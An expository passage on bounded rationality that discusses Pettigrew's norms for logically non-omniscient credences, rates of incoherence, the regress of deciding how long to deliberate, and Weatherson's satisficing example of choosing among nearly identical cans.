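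Hacking's remedy was to judge people by the worlds they haven't yet ruled out, including logically impossible ones. Pettigrew shows how this works for someone with credences in three sentences, A, B and C, where C is "A or B". Until she notices this, all eight ways of making the sentences true or false are open to her, and any credences from 0 to 1 are permissible. Once she notices, only four remain, and her credence in C must be at least as high as her credence in each of A and B, and no higher than their sum. If she also learns that A and B can't both be true, her credence in C must equal the sum. The usual rules of probability therefore apply to her gradually, as she reasons.

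This might seem to excuse people who never bother to reason at all. Pettigrew answers, as Hacking had, with Good's theorem. Reasoning is like an experiment that costs something, and a person ought to do it if

cost of reasoning < expected utility of choosing after it − expected utility of choosing now.

In the example, the right-hand side is $9, so she should work out the digit if doing so costs $5 but not if it costs $20. The same test explains why a logic teacher who is unsure of a simple law deserves more criticism than a first-year student, since the teacher could check it with almost no effort. It also explains why an ideal agent should be logically omniscient but need not know every fact about the world, because it can reason without effort but still needs time and resources to gather evidence.

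A person's credences may not determine how likely she thinks each of her open worlds is, in which case the expected gain from reasoning can have more than one value. Pettigrew requires her to reason only if the gain exceeds the utility she loses by reasoning, under every way of filling in the missing probabilities. The same demand for unanimity often leaves agents with credal sets unable to rank their options, so his test may permit many people not to reason.

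Another worry is that the demand for omniscience returns at a lower level, because a person would have to be certain of any claim that holds in every world she has left open, even if she hasn't realised that it does. Pettigrew replies that only her own thinking can rule out worlds, and that she can't rule out every world where a claim is false without noticing. This reply may cover even Schwarz's chess player, who seems to be a counterexample because he knew each step of the argument against his move. The open worlds need not obey logic, so until he puts the steps together, he may still have left open a world where they are all true and the move is safe. The reply therefore works only if such worlds make sense, which Schwarz doubted.

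### How incoherent is too incoherent?

Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019), in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, object that Hacking's approach leaves little distinction between coherent and incoherent bets, and that approaches like it lack a decision theory. Pettigrew's later paper answers part of this. People can still violate his norm, for instance by being only 50% sure of a law they have proved many times, and his cost test gives a rule for when to reason.

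Seidenfeld and colleagues instead accept that uncertainty about mathematics is incoherent and measure how incoherent it is by dividing the guaranteed loss by some measure of the size of the bets. Suppose exactly one of three events will happen, and a bookmaker pays 60, 70 and 20 cents for three tickets that each pay $1 if their event happens. He pays $1.50 in total and gets back $1, so he is certain to lose a third of what he put at risk. If one divides by what the bettor puts at risk instead, selling the bookmaker only the 60-cent and 70-cent tickets gives a higher rate, 3/7.

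For uncertainty about mathematics, they measure incoherence by dividing the guaranteed loss by the stakes. Someone who gives the true digit of π a probability of 1/10 will sell a ticket for $1 that pays $10 if that digit is correct. She is certain to lose $9, so her degree of incoherence is 0.9. If she calculates further and becomes 99% sure of the right digit, it falls to 0.01.

They also prove that updating by Bayes' rule helps even from an incoherent starting point. Suppose someone who doesn't know the sixth decimal of π keeps picking random points in a circle and counts how many land inside an inscribed square. The share of points in the square approaches 2/π. She starts out uncertain about this number, which is incoherent because mathematics fixes its value. If she updates by Bayes' rule, it is practically certain that her probabilities will converge to the right value and that her degree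 of incoherence will approach 0.

This makes it reasonable to learn from computation, but the measure alone isn't enough to answer Savage's question. In one version of the example, settling the sixth decimal takes 10¹⁶ random points, and nobody would do that for a $10 prize. A degree of 0.9 on a $10 stake means she could lose $9 to an opponent who knows the digit. Whether she should spend anything to prevent that loss depends on the cost of the calculation and whether she will meet such an opponent.

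### Deciding how long to deliberate

Pettigrew's test compares the expected gain from reasoning with the resources it uses, but the comparison itself takes reasoning. The economist John Conlisk described this difficulty in 1996, and Weatherson (2024) discusses his description in *Ties*. Let P be the original decision problem, and let F(P) be the same problem with the resources used in deliberating about P included. Solving F(P) also uses resources, and including those gives F(F(P)), then F(F(F(P))), and so on without end.

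Conlisk thought the later problems in the regress were too convoluted to matter. Weatherson finds this unsatisfying, because a problem that is convoluted to state can still have serious consequences, and because F(F(P)) may be harder than P, so there is no obvious reason to stop there. A logically omniscient agent never faces the regress, because deliberation takes it no time or effort and F(P) is therefore the same as P.

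Weatherson's solution is that a rational person has to follow the procedure that is in fact best for F(P), but doesn't have to work out that it is best. The economist Miles Kimball had suggested that a shopper might spend an afternoon deciding how carefully to check each kind of grocery. Weatherson thinks she is rational if she shops the way she would after such an afternoon, even if she never spends one that way. Since she doesn't have to solve F(P) before acting, she doesn't face the further problem of how long to spend solving it.

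To explain why the standard is F(P) rather than P, Weatherson compares limits on computation with limits on information. We judge people by expected utility rather than by results because we don't call them irrational for missing the best outcome when they lacked the information to find it. Suppose someone can win a reward by saying correctly whether a long formula is a logical truth, and can pay a small fee to have a computer check it. If she can't work out the answer herself, she should pay the fee. A logically omniscient agent would give the answer without checking, but she can't do that any more than she can know tomorrow's weather.

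An obvious objection is that this gives no guidance. Somebody who wonders whether to think for another hour learns only that she should do whatever is best given the drawbacks of delay. Weatherson can fairly reply that every theory stops giving guidance at some point, because a person who had to consult a rule before following any rule would never begin. He also cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell's advice to look at the problem from outside, as the designer of a machine with limited abilities would. This seems right as a standard for judging procedures, and a designer can apply it by testing several and installing the one that does best. It helps a person much less when she faces an unfamiliar decision without tested habits, because she can only guess how long to think.

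### Nearly identical cans

Weatherson applies this to David, who is buying a can of chickpeas. He can take any undamaged can within easy reach. But expected utility theory permits more than one choice only when options are exactly tied, and the cans almost never are. One is slightly closer, another has a tiny dent, and a third has a faded label that suggests it is older. The dent and the label each change the chance of a bad can slightly, perhaps by one in a million, which is enough to break a tie.

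It is sensible for David to pick a can without looking for the best one, even if the cans aren't equally good, because the differences aren't worth the time it takes to find them. Suppose a bad can would do $100 of harm and a small dent adds one in a million to the risk that a can is bad. Avoiding the dent is then worth a hundredth of a cent. If David's time is worth $20 an hour, one second of inspection costs more than fifty times as much.

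Weatherson uses "satisficing" to mean choosing in a way that takes account of the time and effort that choosing takes. For example, David is buying a can of chickpeas and uses a simplified model of the shop in which every undamaged can is safe. He knows the model isn't quite true, but in it the cans are equally good, or nearly so, and he takes the nearest. He also checks the date on the milk and opens the egg carton, because these checks are quick and can reveal a problem. The eggs cost the same as the chickpeas, so what he should check depends on how likely a problem is and how easily he can detect it, as well as on how much he has to lose.

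There is some evidence that people who try to get the best of everything end up less happy. In one study, such job seekers found better-paid jobs but were less satisfied with them. Weatherson is cautious about these findings because there was no effect when people were classified in a different way. Even a real difference between the groups, he adds, wouldn't show that any particular person would gain by changing.

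Weatherson rejects as false the theory that David should maximise expected utility among the cans. A defender could reply that David's options include taking the nearest can without comparing and comparing them all, and that taking the nearest has higher expected utility once his time is counted. That would rescue the theory as a description of what David should do, and it is close to Weatherson's own standard. But the theory still couldn't require David to calculate these expected utilities first, because that would restart the regress.

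A logically omniscient shopper would have less reason than an ordinary one to pick a can arbitrarily. It can work out which can is best on the evidence it already has without spending time or effort, so if one is a millimetre closer and they are otherwise alike, it takes that one. But turning every can round to look for dents still takes time, so Good's theorem doesn't require it to check, because the theorem applies only when looking is free.
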